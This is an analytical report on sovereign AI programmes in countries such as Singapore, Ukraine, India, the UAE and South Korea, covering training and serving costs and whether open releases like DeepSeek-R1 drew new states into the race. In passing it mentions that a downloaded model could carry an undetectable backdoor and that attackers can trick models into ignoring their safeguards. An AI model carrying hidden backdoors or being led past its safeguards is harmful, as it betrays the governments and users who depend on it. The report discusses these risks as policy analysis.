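The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government, trained Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 A100 GPUs for about 7 million GPU-hours. At release it scored 68.7 on the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, against 67.4 for Meta's Llama 2. Abu Dhabi thus had the best open model by that measure 16 months before R1, though GPT-4 was well ahead of both Falcon and Llama 2. The institute then turned to smaller models, which suggests Abu Dhabi was not racing to build the most powerful one. Its main release of May 2025, Falcon-H1, had at most 34 billion weights.

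Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which had earlier adapted a Qwen model to make K2 Think, built K2-V2. The university reported that K2-V2 beat Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and approached the much larger Qwen3, then eight months old. Its successor, K2 Horizon, is the base for the much larger Jais 3, so this laboratory is building bigger models again. Neither institute has a frontier-scale cluster, and the UAE still meets only the first condition.

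Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Switzerland's Apertus model with the national supercomputing centre. Training took about 6 million GPU-hours on up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips, which would have cost about $12 million at the rental price of $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed. The larger version of Apertus averaged 67.5% on a set of general language tests, compared with 69.8% for the year-old Qwen2.5. The developers had other priorities, so they published the training data and code along with the weights, respected websites' requests not to use their text, and covered more than 1,000 languages.

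### India, Japan and the European Union

India offers cheap chips to everyone and larger grants to a few developers. The IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in 2024 with about $1.25 billion over five years, offers tens of thousands of chips at an average subsidised price of less than a dollar an hour. In 2025 it allotted the start-up Sarvam 4,096 H100s for six months. That is about 18 million GPU-hours, six times what DeepSeek-V3's final training run took and about 4% of what a run the size of Grok 4's would take.

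Sarvam released models with 30 billion and 105 billion weights in February 2026 and compared the larger one with the original DeepSeek-R1, which was then a year old. The company has joined Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, in which developers of open models pool research, data and computing. NAVER Cloud (2026) lists Sarvam among the first members and announces that Naver has joined too. India could meet the first condition through BharatGen, the publicly funded university project behind Param2. BharatGen mainly aims to serve Indian languages, and it has far less computing power than frontier developers.

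Japan began by subsidising computing time for domestic developers in 2024. By late 2025 the government was planning to spend around ¥1 trillion (some $6 billion) over five years to support a large domestic model. Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage* names SoftBank, Sony and Honda as backers of what it calls the National Foundation Model Initiative, and cites Germany's Sovereign Open Source Foundation Model Initiative as a similar plan. Japan's budget is large enough to take seriously, though it is spread over more years than Korea's frontier project. With these companies involved, it is again unclear who would direct the training, and there is no sign that a fixed five-year sum would meet the fourth condition.

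OpenEuroLLM is the EU's main model project. Since February 2025, its 20 universities, companies and computing centres have worked on open models for all the EU's official languages, training them on the public supercomputers. The EU pays €20.6 million of the project's €37.4 million budget. The total is more than twice what Motif 3's computing cost, but it also has to cover staff at 20 organisations for three years. OpenEuroLLM could give the EU the public developer that the gigafactories lack, though its deadlines don't depend on a rival. In October 2025, the Commission announced a separate Frontier AI Initiative to bring Europe's developers together around more capable models, an aim closer to the one the test requires.

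Britain and Canada have mainly bought computing for others to use. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol gives researchers access to 5,448 GH200 chips. The British government's Foundation Model Taskforce decided that a national "BritGPT" would be a poor use of public money. Canada's C$2 billion strategy pays for public supercomputers, private data centres and computing time for companies. Neither government directs an institution that trains large models, so both programmes fail the first condition.

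### A model that no supplier can withdraw

The best argument for these projects is that a country needs a model it can rely on if it loses access to American ones, even if its own is worse. The American government showed in June 2026 that it could cut off foreign users of the best models, and *Against Comparative Advantage* expects access to become more conditional as companies worry about misuse and distillation and Washington uses access as leverage. It argues that open models are an uncertain replacement. Alibaba did not release the weights of its two latest Qwen models, and a Chinese model could contain a backdoor that researchers have no reliable way to find. A state-backed lab would still use American systems when it could, but its own model would be an "always-on fallback".

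The essay's historical example is POSCO, the South Korean steel company. In 1969 the World Bank advised Korea against making steel because the country had no iron ore and little domestic demand, but by 1981 the bank called POSCO the world's most efficient producer. POSCO shows that a country can create an advantage it did not start with. The example is weaker as a forecast for AI, because steel from a new mill was as good as anyone else's, while a new lab's model competes with better ones that anyone can download for free.

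The main objection to the fallback argument is that nobody can withdraw a downloaded file either, and Ergo scores more than twice as high as the best Korean model in the December ranking. A national model has to offer something that a downloaded one lacks, such as known training data or fluency in the national language. The stronger reason to train one is that open releases might stop. A government with an experienced team could then keep improving the last good open model, while one that had only downloaded models would first have to hire a team. Kan and colleagues make a similar point about a customer stuck in 2028 with a model from 2027. On this argument, the skills are worth more than the model, and Motif's $15 million suggests that a country can acquire them cheaply.

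### What a joint frontier project would cost

In an interview with Reed (2026), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that a frontier model of its own is the only secure option for a country that would be harmed by being even a few months behind. He estimates that a group of allied democracies, such as the G7 without the United States plus Australia and South Korea, would need about $500 billion over four years and about 3 million B200-generation chips. He calls these figures educated guesses.

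At 500 B200s per megawatt, 3 million chips would need 6 gigawatts. Building and equipping that capacity would cost about $230 billion at Epoch AI's rates, a little under half of the $500 billion total. The rest would have to cover staff, data, electricity and newer chips over the four years. The total averages $125 billion a year, about two and a half times what OpenAI has committed to computing in 2026. Korea's planned 4.7 trillion won is less than 1% of the total. Leicht expects the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, so a project that started now would need close to $600 billion.

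Leicht thinks the countries could afford to train their own models but probably won't. A finance ministry would have to borrow for a venture with no obvious customers. The project would aim for independence from the United States, but it would need American chips and the American coding agents that frontier researchers now rely on. A US government that restricted Anthropic's models because of their hacking abilities would have little reason to supply chips for a foreign equivalent, and it could retaliate elsewhere, for instance over intelligence sharing with Europe. Leicht would rather allies made themselves indispensable to the American supply chain in return for access.

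The case for spending $500 billion depends on how much harm a short delay would do. Leicht points out that learning of a new material a few months late hardly matters if a factory takes two years to start making it. A similar delay would matter a great deal in cyber defence, or in an economy so automated that each improvement led quickly to the next.

A joint project would almost by definition meet the test's conditions on computing and aims, and its members could set up an institution to direct together. Responding to rivals would be harder, because a dozen parliaments would have to approve more funding each time an American lab doubled its budget.

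## Building on open models instead of training

A government that cannot raise $500 billion can still have a national model for a few million dollars by starting from weights that someone else has trained. Singapore has done this with models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Nvidia, and Ukraine is doing it with one from Google. Whether the result can adequately replace a model trained at home depends on how good the open models are, how long companies keep publishing them, and what it costs to run one for a whole population.

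### How a team adapts a model

Singapore's SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages In One Network) project is the best documented example. AI Singapore, a state-funded programme, runs it.

The team starts by choosing a base model that is small enough for its users to run, already has some knowledge of the local languages, and has a licence that permits changes. For a version of its language model released in November 2025, AI Singapore chose Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion weights. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM* reports that Alibaba had trained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects.

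The team then continues pretraining on local text, using the same algorithm but starting from the base model's weights. *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on another Southeast Asian model, reports that the Qwen version of SEA-LION was trained on about 100 billion extra tokens in seven languages. That is less than 0.3% of Qwen3's original training text. The version built on Google's Gemma 3 got about 500 billion extra tokens in eleven languages.

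Some teams also change the tokenizer at this stage, though AI Singapore kept Qwen's. Lapa LLM, a Ukrainian model based on Gemma, replaces 80,000 of the 250,000 entries in Gemma's vocabulary. Lviv Polytechnic, whose researchers helped develop Lapa, reports that it needs about a third fewer tokens for the same Ukrainian tasks. Using fewer tokens reduces the compute needed both to train the model and to generate each answer.

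Next the team tunes the model's behaviour by training it on example requests with good answers, then on pairs of answers in which one is labelled as better. *SEA-LION* (2025) reports that this took about 1,350 GPU-hours for a 9-billion-parameter model based on Gemma and 1,024 for an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama, or about seven and five days respectively on the team's eight H100s.

Finally, someone has to run the model, ideally on machines the country controls. This is the only step whose cost grows with the number of users.

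| Step | Example | H100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the base model | Qwen3-32B, at Alibaba's expense | 5.9 million | $12 million |
| Continued pretraining | Qwen version of SEA-LION, 100 billion tokens | 16,000 | $33,000 |
| Continued pretraining | Gemma version of SEA-LION, 500 billion tokens | 69,000 | $137,000 |
| Tuning behaviour | Earlier Gemma version, 9 billion weights | 1,350 | $2,700 |
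| Running a model for a year | 10 million daily users | 5.3 million | $10.5 million |

Only the tuning hours in the table come from the developers. The pretraining rows are estimates that assume six operations per weight per token and DeepSeek-V3's efficiency. A smaller team would probably be less efficient, so continued pretraining could cost several times the table's figure. Even then, it would cost much less than training the base model, which Singapore got for free, or serving users for a year.

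However, chip time is a small part of a national programme's cost. Singapore put S$70 million into its programme in December 2023, according to AFPBB News' *【三里河中国経済観察】中国の「トークン」海外展開、東南アジアの現地語AIモデルを後押し* (2026), an article from the Chinese state news agency CNS. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that an adapted national model costs single-digit millions of dollars. Most of the difference presumably pays for staff, text collection and failed attempts. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure similarly left out its earlier research.

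### Singapore's changes of base model

TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) describes the November 2025 version as a change of supplier. The older models contained little knowledge of the region. CNS reports that an early version, built on a Western model, listed Venezuela as a member of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

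AI Singapore has continued to use several suppliers rather than switching completely from one to another. The same generation of SEA-LION included the Gemma version. AI Singapore's *Qwen SEA LION v4.5 27B IT* describes a later model built on Alibaba's Qwen3.6, which went through behaviour tuning but no continued pretraining. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), the September technical report, covers models built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3. Adaptation raised the larger model's score on SEA-HELM, a set of tests in Southeast Asian languages, from 49.3 to 63.4, and the smaller model's from 46.1 to 51.6.

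AI Singapore developed the SEA-HELM benchmark, so its models' high rankings on it are weak evidence that they beat competing models. Their gains over the base models are better evidence because both took the same tests, and the larger model's 14-point gain suggests that training on local text still helps a good deal.

### Ukraine's delays

Ukraine's model, Siaivo ("radiance"), has cost the state little but taken longer than planned. According to Digital State UA's government page *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model*, Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, is funding and leading the work and will hand the finished model to the state. The Ministry of Digital Transformation gathers data and coordinates the experts.

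The team developing Ukraine's national LLM, Siaivo, began with Gemma 3. In June, Ekonomichna Pravda's *Розробку національної LLM "Сяйво" планують завершити в листопаді цього року* (2026) reported that the team had moved to the newer Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, though Minfin's *Україна готує власний аналог ChatGPT* (2026) still named Gemma 3 in October. The team first trained a model with 4 billion parameters to rehearse each step before paying for the large one.

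Ekonomichna Pravda reports that the ministry and Kyivstar first promised a model by December 2025, then by late spring 2026. The next target was mid-November. According to the outlet's *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво" у січні 2027*, they now plan to release a test version by the end of December and open public access in January 2027.

A shortage of text is a likelier cause of the delays than a shortage of chips. If the team used as much text as Singapore did for its Qwen version, 100 H100s could finish the continued pretraining in about a week. The state archives handed over 10 terabytes of documents in April, but in November Kyivstar's chief executive, Oleksandr Komarov, was still announcing that the company had received access to "the first Ukrainian datasets", Interfax-Ukraine's *Kyivstar aims to become leading AI player in Ukraine* (2026) reports.

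Other teams have already published Ukrainian models based on Gemma, including Lapa and MamayLM. The second version of MamayLM, from the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT, comes with 12 billion or 27 billion weights. The state's model will therefore have to be better than free alternatives built the same way.

Oleksandr Bornyakov, then Ukraine's acting digital minister, defended the choice of Gemma in the foreword to *Open Source* (2026), a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, arguing that "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box". The arrangement gives Ukraine a model that nobody can withdraw. It also leaves Google as the supplier of both the base model and Vertex AI, the project's cloud platform, although sensitive data stays in Ukraine, according to Total Telecom's *Kyivstar Google to build sovereign Ukrainian LLM*. The New Voice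 of Ukraine's *Ukraine's Digital Transformation Ministry to build major AI data center* (2026) reports that in October the ministry was still looking for private investors for a large domestic data centre.

### K2 Think and Rakuten

Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence built the reasoning model K2 Think from Qwen before it trained K2-V2 from scratch. Adapting an open model therefore did not stop the university from training its own, and may have been useful practice.

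The Japanese online retailer Rakuten has a large Japanese-language model that is reportedly built on DeepSeek-V3. If so, the company avoided a training run of 2.8 million GPU-hours. Neither K2 Think nor a Rakuten model built on DeepSeek-V3 would meet South Korea's from-scratch rule.

### The chips needed to serve a country

A country that adopts a model instead of training one still has to pay to run it. Suppose 10 million people each use 5,000 tokens a day, which is a few long conversations. Together they use 50 billion tokens a day, or about 580,000 a second. If one chip handles 1,000 tokens a second, the country needs roughly 600 chips.

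The assumed speed is cautious for an H100. LMSYS's system for serving DeepSeek's models processed about 6,500 input tokens and generated nearly 2,800 output tokens per second per chip. Even if all 5,000 tokens were output, about 210 chips would be enough at that speed. Demand would rise in the evening and fall at night, and 600 chips would cover a peak of nearly three times the average.

Commercial prices offer a rough check on the 600-chip estimate. Cloudflare's *gemma-sea-lion-v4-27b-it* lists a SEA-LION model at $0.35 per million tokens read and $0.56 per million written. At those prices, 50 billion tokens a day would cost $6.4 million to $10.2 million a year, depending on the mix, while renting 600 H100s at $2 an hour would cost $10.5 million. The SEA-LION model is far smaller than DeepSeek's, so the similar costs suggest only that 600 chips is the right order of magnitude.

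Almost any state could afford to install 600 H100s with their servers and network, which would cost about $29 million at Epoch AI's rates and draw less than a megawatt. That cost is at the bottom of the range Woodward and Rogoyski give for a government's own inference capacity, tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

AI agents need much more compute because they work through many steps for each request and read files, web pages and their own earlier output. If each person used a hundred times as many tokens, the country would need 58 million tokens a second and, at the same speed per chip, about 58,000 chips. These would draw about 74 megawatts and cost around $2.8 billion. The system would be more than twice the size of JUPITER and larger than the EU requires for the first phase of a large gigafactory.

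The assumed speed of 1,000 tokens a second is probably too low for agents, since most of the tokens they process are input. If nine in ten tokens were input, LMSYS's speeds would reduce the total to about 10,000 chips, costing nearly $500 million. Caching text the model has already processed would reduce the total further, and a tokenizer as efficient as Lapa's would cut it by another third for Ukrainian.

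The hundredfold increase is an assumption, and actual use could be much lower or higher. But at either 10,000 or 58,000 chips, a country that never trains a model would still want a cluster comparable to those governments announced in 2025. A small inference budget is enough only if people use the models mostly for chat.

### The argument against national training

The Tony Blair Institute argues that national models trained from scratch are rarely a good use of public money. Such a model would fall behind within months, the money could have paid for data, tools or domestic companies, and the country would still depend on foreign chips and cloud services. Woodward and Rogoyski reach a similar conclusion for states that start with little capability. Their case rests on four premises:

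1. Open models are good enough for what a country needs to do.
2. Developers will keep publishing them.
3. A country can trust a model that it did not train.
4. What a country needs is to run models, not to make them.

If all of these hold, a government gains little from a training run that it could not get from a download.

### Whether open models are good enough

Open models trail the best closed ones by between three months and most of a year, depending on the test. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that even a small lag may be harmful. Companies with weaker AI could lose to foreign competitors in markets with thin margins, as traders already do when their connections are microseconds slower. Officials could struggle with a flood of AI-written filings and legal challenges. His most serious concern is security, because attackers can steal strong models, trick closed ones into ignoring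 their safeguards, or download open ones that are nearly as good. He thinks a country cannot safely defend itself with weaker AI than its attackers have.

Tests of hacking ability partly support him. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by the British and American governments. One test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest closed models used an average of 20 of the flaws to run code of their own choosing, the most serious result, while K3 did so with none. Another test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the leading American models reached step 28.5 and the strongest completed it six or seven times in ten.

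The comparison exaggerates what a customer of a closed model would gain, because the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards. Much defensive work, such as sorting logs, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first, also does not need the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski still call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity". That seems right, because an open model can protect a hospital against familiar attacks but probably not find a new flaw before the best closed model does.

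None of this favours a national model, which would normally lag further, as South Korea's do. Leicht agrees and concludes that countries should import frontier AI under long-term agreements. He also warns that governments with a weaker domestic product tend to push their citizens into using it. South Korea's quota for Korean models in its new free AI services could become an example.

### Whether developers will keep publishing

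Leicht doubts that the supply of strong open models is reliable. American companies find it hard to earn money from models they give away. Chinese companies may be publishing theirs to win market share, and they may stop once other countries depend on them. Alibaba has already withheld the weights of its newest Qwen models. The Chinese government could also forbid publication, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese targets.

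The US government could also restrict the use of open models. In July 2026, 179 founders and companies wrote to officials to oppose restrictions that the government was reportedly considering on Chinese open-weight models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement supporting open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign it and argued the opposite that week. If the US government could decide which open models its allies may use, it would control both their main supply of AI and their backup.

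A country can partly protect itself by keeping copies of the weights and enough machines to run them. It can also choose among several publishers, including Google, Amazon, Nvidia and the Chinese companies. But a stored model falls further behind as newer ones come out. If every developer stopped publishing now, the best open model would go from about three months behind the frontier to about fifteen months behind in a year.

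The remedy for that is a team that can train its own model, and supporters of adoption mostly agree. The Tony Blair Institute calls it a paradox that countries do not need to build models but do need the capacity to build them. Singapore has some of that capacity. Leslie Teo, who leads SEA-LION, told 何 in an interview for *AI連何時會吃榴槤都懂！新加坡讓巨頭繞不過它* that the team had built its first models from scratch and could do so again in the worst case.

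Adaptation alone probably would not teach those skills. A team whose largest run took 16,000 GPU-hours has never had to keep thousands of chips working together for two months, or to choose a model's architecture and deal with the consequences. The risk that open models will stop being released therefore justifies paying for an occasional training run on the scale of Motif's, but not for an attempt to reach the frontier.

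### Trust and lock-in

A government might distrust a downloaded model because someone could have hidden unwanted behaviour in it. The Tony Blair Institute concedes that experts can audit ordinary software line by line but not a neural network's weights. Running the model on domestic machines does stop users' data from reaching the developer. On that basis, the founders argued in their July letter that officials should be stricter about models that a foreign company operates remotely than about published weights on domestic servers. But running a model domestically would not reveal whether it gave subtly bad advice, so governments with sensitive uses have a reason to prefer a model whose training data they know, such as Switzerland's Apertus.

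Dependence on one family of models is probably a more common risk. The institute distinguishes two forms. Vertical lock-in occurs when a model brings its maker's preferred chips, cloud and standards with it. Huawei, for instance, has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. Horizontal lock-in occurs when so many applications depend on one family that replacing it would mean rebuilding them.

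Qwen is the obvious candidate to build on. The Business Times' *Alibaba’s Qwen hits 3 billion downloads, outpacing China and US AI rivals* (2026) reports that Alibaba's models had passed three billion downloads by August. Downloads are a poor measure of dependence, since one team may fetch the same model many times. The institute also puts Chinese models at 50% to 60% of recent adoption of new open models, and American ones at 25% to 30%.

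SEA-LION is the best evidence that a country can avoid this. AI Singapore has used base models from four companies because it owns the regional text and the SEA-HELM tests it needs to repeat the work. With those, another adaptation run costs tens of thousands of dollars in chip time. Teo told 何 that suppliers know his team would walk away from a high price. He also thinks a public ranking makes every developer improve its models for the region, which would benefit Singapore even when people there use foreign products.

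Ukraine is less able to switch base models, since it has changed models only within Google's family. Its archives and court records would still be useful with any other base model. Horizontal lock-in is harder to avoid in both countries, because the ministries and companies that build applications must also be willing to change those applications.

### Whether running models is the real need

The institute expects most of AI's value to come from using it in existing industries and public services, which depends more on good data, software and staff than on a domestic model. Woodward and Rogoyski add that most of the legal risk also arises when a model runs, because that is when it handles citizens' data.

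The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic show the limits of this view. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that on 26 June, two weeks after imposing the licence requirement, the US Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from it for the more specialised of the two models. Foreign users regained the more widely used model on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. A government with enough of its own servers could have kept its chatbots and document tools working throughout, but it could not have run the models it had lost, because Anthropic does not publish their weights. Domestic servers are therefore not enough for a country that needs the strongest model available.

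Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. Europe, though a US ally, built its own system, Galileo, because the United States could deny others its GPS signal in a crisis. Governments may likewise build their own AI models even where it looks wasteful. But a national model is a weaker answer than Galileo, which does much the same job as GPS, because no government outside the United States and China has trained a model that could have replaced the two that Anthropic withdrew.

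Leicht sorts the risks of importing AI into three levels: suppliers may raise prices, they may ration capacity when chips are scarce, or their government may cut a country off. Competition between suppliers deals with the first, and spreading computing power over several countries helps with the second. For the third, he recommends a few secure data centres for national security work and a developer in an allied country whose models are somewhat behind the frontier. He suggests that Mistral could be that developer for Europe, with allies' purchases helping to keep it in business. Under that plan, one company would train models, and most of the countries that rely on it would still use models trained elsewhere.

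## Whether open releases drew new states into the race

The worry about DeepSeek-R1 and Llama is that free, capable models encouraged more states to compete at the frontier and so made AI development more dangerous. It depends on four claims:

1. Governments concluded from R1 that a latecomer could compete with the leaders.
2. This conclusion changed what they spent.
3. The new spending aims at frontier models.
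4. A race with more competitors is more dangerous.

### What officials said about DeepSeek

Eight days after R1 came out, spokesperson Thomas Regnier took questions about DeepSeek at the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 28/01/2025* (2025). The news aggregator fm.kiselev.is quotes him as saying that the race for AI was "far from being over". *China's DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* (Bertuzzi, 2025) describes an internal document from the Commission's AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules on general-purpose models. The office worried that DeepSeek might accelerate the global race and that competitors would compromise on safety as they rushed to release new models.

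India's response was more specific. On 30 January, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT, said that an Indian language model would be ready within ten months. According to The Statesman's *India to develop its own AI model in next 10 months*, he said that DeepSeek had trained on 2,000 GPUs and ChatGPT on 25,000, while India now had 15,000 high-end ones. Inc42's *India Planning To Build Its Own LLM* reports that he wanted the country to follow DeepSeek's example. The comparison was misleading, because many users would share India's chips and DeepSeek's 2,000 covered only V3's final training run. Still, this is the clearest case of a minister citing DeepSeek as a reason for a national training project.

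Vaishnaw also drew the opposite lesson, promising at the same launch to run the Chinese model DeepSeek on Indian servers, according to Business Standard's *India to host DeepSeek on its servers to address privacy concerns*.

At the Paris AI summit on 10 and 11 February, a French official who had helped organise it said that some companies wanted people to believe it was "game over", but that the news from China showed otherwise. The Irish Times' *Europe tries to close the large gap as the global AI race* (2025) reports the remark and President Macron's claim that the EU was "back in the race". *DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes European start-ups that took R1 as a hint that they could compete despite having less capital and computing power than American firms.

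Von der Leyen (2025), the most senior European official, did not mention DeepSeek in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, delivered in Paris. She said the race was "far from over", nearly the same words Regnier used. But she gave a different reason, that the frontier keeps moving and key industries have only begun to adopt AI. She said Europe should focus on adoption, where it could truly lead. That weakens the EU's claim to be aiming at the frontier, although she announced the gigafactories in the same speech.

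It is harder to tell whether open releases influenced the Gulf's leaders. Peng Xiao of G42 and Tareq Amin of Humain talk about exporting AI services and finding paying customers, but those remarks date from 2026 and are poor evidence of what Abu Dhabi and Riyadh thought of DeepSeek when they committed the money. In South Korea, vice minister Ryu Je-myung linked the frontier project to the release of Claude Mythos, a closed American model.

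### Plans older than R1

Several governments had approved large AI investments before R1's release, so R1 cannot have caused that spending. *Sovereign Large Language Models*, published on 15 January 2025, five days before R1, records what already existed. Brazil had committed $4.2 billion to AI, including $200 million for a national language model. Bulgaria's government had invested $100 million in BgGPT, a model trained mostly on Bulgarian text, and the Netherlands had put €204.5 million into AI. Canada had announced its C$2 billion computing strategy in 2024, and Britain had announced the Isambard-AI supercomputer in 2023.

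The programmes at the centre of the debate also had earlier versions:

| Programme | In place before R1 | Added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| India | $1.25 billion mission, approved in 2024 | Call for national models; 34,000 shared chips by May 2025 |
| EU | AI Factories, with seven hosts from the 2024 round | Six more AI Factories; the gigafactories |
| UAE | Falcon models; a stake in the American Stargate | The 5-gigawatt campus |
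| Saudi Arabia | ALLaM models | Humain |
| South Korea | Companies' own models and chips | The model competition; the frontier project |

India's government had already chosen ten companies to supply 18,693 GPUs when Vaishnaw spoke, ten days after R1's release, and a purchase of that size takes longer than that to arrange. The public university project behind Param2 also predates R1. The next steps came quickly. Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Empanels About 19,000 GPUs, Plans to Develop 6-8 LLMs* reports that the government wanted to support six to eight Indian models, and Digital India's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) announced three more developers by the end of May. R1 probably sped up the model projects and gave the minister an argument for them, but the money came from an existing budget. The models took longer than ten months, and Sarvam released its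 own in February 2026.

The EU's AI Factories date from a package of measures in February 2024 and a change in the law that June, but the gigafactories came later. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) explains that AI Factories could develop only "middle-range" models, and that Europe therefore needed larger facilities.

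R1 is unlikely to have been the origin of the gigafactory plan. The Commission included the plan in its Competitiveness Compass, an economic strategy published on 29 January 2025, nine days after R1's release. Officials could hardly have devised and agreed on a programme of that size in that time, though R1 may have helped them win support for it.

Abu Dhabi's interest in AI compute predated R1. Its fund MGX was a founding investor in Stargate, which President Trump announced the day after R1 came out, so MGX must have decided to back American AI data centres on a very large scale before the reaction to R1.

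South Korea fits the claim best, because the government launched its competition five months after R1. DeepSeek's publications also evidently helped a newcomer, SK Telecom. According to CNAS, the company's first model, A.X K1, is a mixture-of-experts model trained with 8-bit arithmetic and DeepSeek's method of compressing the working memory. Training ran for about 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips, or at most 2.7 million GPU-hours, slightly fewer than V3 took. This doesn't settle whether Korea would have held the competition without DeepSeek's methods.

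### Other reasons to spend

Stargate is the most obvious rival explanation in Europe because it was announced a day after R1's release. Agence Europe headlined its report *EU struggles to compete with Donald Trump's massive AI project Stargate*, and a joint statement by EIT Digital and two other European AI bodies cited both Stargate and DeepSeek as reasons for Europe to act.

The timing of the investments doesn't show whether R1 or Stargate prompted them, but what governments bought may. R1 suggested that a good team could do a lot with 2,000 chips, while Stargate suggested that competing would take enormous data centres. The gigafactories look like a response to Stargate. In its *AI Continent Action Plan* (April 2025), the European Commission acknowledges that better training techniques have made models more efficient but argues that frontier models still need vast computing power. It describes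 sites with more than 100,000 chips that would train models with "hundreds of trillions" of weights, at least 300 times as many as V3 has. A government guided by DeepSeek's low costs would probably have asked for a smaller cluster and more researchers.

American chip controls were another motive. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule", which would have limited sales of advanced chips to most countries, including several EU members. EU AI Policy Monitor's *DeepSeek and Trump 2.0* reports that two European commissioners expressed concern and that Poland was particularly upset.

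The withdrawal of the US AI diffusion rule explains the timing of the Gulf announcements much better than R1 does. The Trump administration announced the withdrawal on 13 May 2025, the day after Saudi Arabia launched Humain and two days before the UAE campus was unveiled. The rule would have capped both countries' chip purchases, and a plan for 500,000 chips a year would have been hard to fit under its limits.

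The Gulf states have wanted for decades to earn money from something other than oil, which can explain why they invest abroad and in new industries but not why they turned to AI data centres in 2025. In *The Great AI Game*, a paper for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), Späth (2026) puts the AI-related commitments that the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar made during Trump's visit at about $2 trillion. That is far more than the three countries could plausibly spend on their own models.

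Distrust of American cloud companies, which Chatham House emphasises, is the most widespread motive outside the Gulf. CNAS finds that governments wary of foreign models and clouds are investing in computing power they control. Open models may have raised this spending without starting a race, because a ministry with its own servers needs a good model to run on them, and before Llama 3.1 no free model was near the frontier. The infrastructure projects CNAS tracks began to accelerate in mid-2024, about when Meta released Llama 3.1, but this one coincidence of dates is weak evidence of a link.

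CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) starts counting on 1 December 2022 to capture the wave of government investment that ChatGPT set off, before Llama and DeepSeek-R1 were released. Sixteen governments were backing projects in 2023. ChatGPT was a closed product that showed governments AI mattered but gave them no reason to think they could match it.

### What the sovereign AI projects buy

The CNAS index includes a project outside the United States and China only if an official document supports it, the state makes a real contribution of money or resources, and the project has a declared national purpose. If the budget is public, it must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models or data. CNAS excludes verbal endorsements and ordinary purchases of commercial AI services.

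Of the 184 projects in the index, 59% are infrastructure, 32% are models and 9% are data collections. Infrastructure's share of new projects rose from 62% in the second half of 2025 to 80% in the first half of 2026, according to CNAS.

These are shares of projects, and the money is far more concentrated. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the ten largest spenders for about 90%. These totals are unreliable, though. CNAS lists the Abu Dhabi government's AI cloud at $3.54 billion, but its roughly 4,000 Nvidia chips, including servers and buildings, should cost around $300 million at Epoch AI's rates. The larger figure probably covers a wider programme of digital services.

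A high share of infrastructure does not show that governments are aiming for the frontier, because the same chips can train a model or run one. Späth cites an estimate by the property firm JLL that inference accounted for about a quarter of demand for data centre capacity in 2025 and will overtake training by 2030. A government that builds a data centre now may therefore be planning to serve future users.

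Project size is a better guide to whether a state has joined the race. Ten countries entered the index for the first time in the first half of 2026, including Cambodia, Ghana, Paraguay and Papua New Guinea, and all ten are lower- or middle-income economies. Forty per cent of the countries in the index back only one project each. One of the newer projects, at the University of Cape Town, has a grant of about $4.2 million for shared computing and expects around 100 users in its first year. The grant is smaller than the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run, and it has to fund a service for several years. Countries like these have entered the index, but they are not close to competing in the race.

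The model projects more closely fit the claim that open releases drew new states into the race, but they are small. CNAS finds that the number of models states train from scratch has roughly doubled every year, and that these models now make up about 40% of all model projects. If R1 had persuaded many governments to start training models, growth should have jumped after January 2025, but the steady doubling suggests it did not. CNAS attributes the growth to fear of losing access to foreign models.

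About two-thirds of the from-scratch models have fewer than 70 billion weights, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Some are still useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. Of the 40 language-model projects in the first version of the index that disclose how they were built, Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counted 17 built from scratch, 19 built on open weights and 4 that did both.

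Independent reviews agree that most governments are not in a position to compete. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that more governments are pursuing sovereign AI, while advanced model development and large-scale computing remain concentrated in a few countries. Brookings (2026) concludes that almost no country can control every layer of the technology, and warns that trying to do so can waste public money on duplicate or stranded projects. The main exceptions are the EU's stated plans for its gigafactories and Korea's frontier project, but neither has yet given a state-directed developer a frontier-scale cluster.

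### How a race can lead to disaster

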